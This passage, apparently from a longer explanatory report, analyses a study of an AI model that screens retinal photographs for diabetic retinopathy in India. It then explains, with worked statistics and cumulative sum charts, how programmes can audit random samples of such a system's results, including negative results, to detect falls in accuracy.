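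The model rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger ones, possibly because older people more often have cloudy lenses and pupils that don't dilate fully. Patients over 60 made up about a third of the sample. If they made up two thirds, the overall rejection rate would rise from 21% to about 27% even if nothing was wrong at the clinic, so the threshold for an alarm on rejections should depend on patients' ages.

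Among gradable photographs, the results were good:

| Condition | Cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Cases not referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or proliferative retinopathy | 146 | 97.0% | 96.4% | 50.7% | 0% |
| Sight-threatening disease | 398 | 95.9% | 94.9% | 67.9% | 3.7% |

Sight-threatening disease also includes diabetic macular edema, a swelling in the centre of the retina. The last column differs from the sensitivity because the clinics referred anyone with moderate retinopathy or an ungradable photograph. The model graded four severe or proliferative cases as moderate, so those patients still got a referral.

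The model had probably rejected photographs of some of the other severe cases. Four errors and a sensitivity of 97.0% imply about 133 cases, but the graders found 146. Counting the remaining 13 as missed would lower the sensitivity to 88%. The rejections did no harm here only because the clinics referred patients whose photographs were rejected. If a clinic sent those patients home, the published sensitivity would not include the cases it missed.

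The model missed none of the 146 severe cases in the sample, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe or proliferative disease since 2019, which is 3.7% of 600,000. However, the 3.7% comes from gradable photographs only. Applying it to the 86.9% that were gradable gives about 19,300. The disease rate among the rest is unknown.

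### Who ran the Indian study and what it leaves open

Most of the researchers worked for Google, which developed the model, for its partner Verily, or for Aravind, which uses the model, so they had an interest in a good result. Random sampling and outside graders still leave less room for bias than a hand-picked test would. Retinal Physician describes an independent test of eight such systems on about 200,000 screening visits in London, in which the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%.

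The photographs on which the graders couldn't agree were probably among the hardest, so leaving them out may have raised the measured accuracy. The graders also had to judge macular edema from fatty deposits in an ordinary photograph, which is less reliable than using a scan of the retina's layers. The patients came from one Indian state, Tamil Nadu, and the results may differ elsewhere.

The article's main gap for monitoring is that it combines four and a half years of samples into one set of results. A model that was right 97% of the time in 2019 and 93% in 2023 could have the same average as one that stayed at 95%. The quarterly samples could reveal such a decline, but only if someone looked at them in order.

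### Why random audits have to include negative results

When a clinic refers a patient, an eye doctor examines them and can discover a false positive. Nobody examines a patient sent home with a normal result, so a missed case may stay hidden until the patient loses some sight. Finding these errors requires checking a random sample of the normal results, as with the injury reports that software codes alone.

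*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with chest X-rays. Hospitals normally find mistakes by auditing radiologists' reports, but they can't do this for X-rays that radiologists don't read. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that AI has called normal. Relying on staff to report errors probably wouldn't be enough, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

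An English evaluation of eye-screening software used a rule of this kind, with people grading every positive result and a random 10% of the negative ones. England screens about 2.2 million people a year, and Retinal Physician calculates that the best system in the London test would remove about 1.7 million of those cases from human grading. A 10% audit would then cover about 170,000 cases a year, enough to detect quite small changes, but a clinic in Thailand couldn't check anywhere near that many.

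### How many cases to check

The number of cases a programme has to regrade depends mainly on how small a fall in accuracy it wants to detect. Suppose a model has been right 95% of the time, and experts regrade a random batch of 200 cases. The standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the measured accuracy, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

An alarm set three standard errors below the baseline goes off when accuracy is below about 90.4%, which means 20 or more errors in a batch instead of the usual 10. If the model hasn't changed, chance produces that many errors in only about one batch in 375. But if accuracy has fallen to 90%, doubling the error rate, the average batch has 20 errors and the alarm goes off in only 53% of batches.

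Larger batches detect more. With the alarm still three standard errors below 95%, these are the approximate sizes needed to catch a fall in nine batches out of ten:

| Accuracy falls to | Cases to regrade per batch |
|---|---|
| 90% | 430 |
| 92.5% | 1,600 |
| 94% | 9,200 |

Google's 400 photographs a quarter would therefore be about enough to catch a fall to 90%, but far too few to catch a fall to 94%. The total number of patients hardly matters, because a random sample of 400 is about as precise when a programme screens 150,000 people a quarter as when it screens 15,000.

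Moving the alarm closer to the baseline also catches more, but causes more false alarms. With batches of 200 and an alarm two standard errors below 95%, the programme would catch a fall to 90% in 79% of batches. When nothing was wrong, the alarm would still go off in 2.4% of batches. Over 12 monthly batches, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 25%. If 45 sites each checked their own batch every month, there would be about one false alarm a month.

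Pooling all the results so far and testing them again after each batch doesn't avoid this problem. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm when run once has about a 19% risk of at least one when repeated on the growing total after each of ten equal batches. Pooling also makes a recent fall slower to detect, because the good results from earlier years outweigh the recent ones.

### Adding up evidence with a cumulative sum chart

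A cumulative sum chart combines evidence from several batches without letting old successes hide a new fault. It keeps a running sum of the errors above a chosen number. If the programme expects 10 errors per batch and wants to detect a rise to 16, which is a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92%, it can use the midpoint, 13:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + errors in this batch − 13)

While the model works normally, most batches have fewer than 13 errors and the sum stays at or near 0. It can't go below 0, so a long run of good batches builds up no credit. When the error rate rises, the sum starts to climb. Suppose the alarm level is 9 and accuracy falls after the first batch:

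| Batch | Errors | Accuracy | Errors minus 13 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 95.5% | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 92.5% | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 91.5% | +4 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 93.0% | +1 | 7 |
| 5 | 18 | 91.0% | +5 | 12 |

No batch has 20 errors, so the single-batch alarm never goes off, but the chart raises an alarm at the fifth batch. On average, the chart takes just under four batches to detect a fall to 92%, while the single-batch alarm takes between five and six. The chart also gives fewer false alarms, about one in 500 batches.

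The chart has little advantage over the single-batch alarm when accuracy falls suddenly by a large amount. If accuracy drops to 90%, the chart catches the change within two batches 83% of the time, compared with 78% for the single-batch alarm, but it is less likely to catch the change in the first batch. A programme can use both and keep false alarms rare by setting each alarm level slightly higher.

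This method still produces false alarms over repeated checks, but less often. If 45 sites each kept a chart, one of them would raise a false alarm about every 11 rounds of checking. The baseline also has to be accurate. If the model was right 94% of the time from the start and the programme assumed 95%, each batch would average two more errors than expected, and the chart would raise an alarm much more often even though accuracy had not declined.

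Checking in small batches shortens the wait. If a batch of 200 photographs takes a quarter to collect, four batches take a year. The programme could instead regrade about 15 photographs a week, subtract 1 from the week's errors instead of 13 from the quarter's, and update the sum weekly. The amount of regrading would stay the same, but the programme could detect a serious fault within weeks. It would have to recalculate the alarm level for the smaller batches.

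As in the loan example, overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. About 10% of the gradable photographs in India showed sight-threatening disease, so a batch of 200 would contain about 20 cases. If the model's sensitivity fell from 96% to 80%, it would miss four of them instead of one. Overall accuracy would fall by only 1.6 percentage points, which is about as much as it varies by chance in a batch of that size.

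The Indian sample had about 22 sight-threatening cases per quarter, including eight that were severe or proliferative. With 22 cases, chance typically moves the measured sensitivity by about 4 percentage points, and with eight, a single miss lowers it by 12.5 points. To detect missed disease early, a programme therefore needs to chart missed cases separately and regrade more of the patients whom the model called healthy. At the rate in the Indian study, regrading 200 of those patients would find about one missed sight-threatening case on average.
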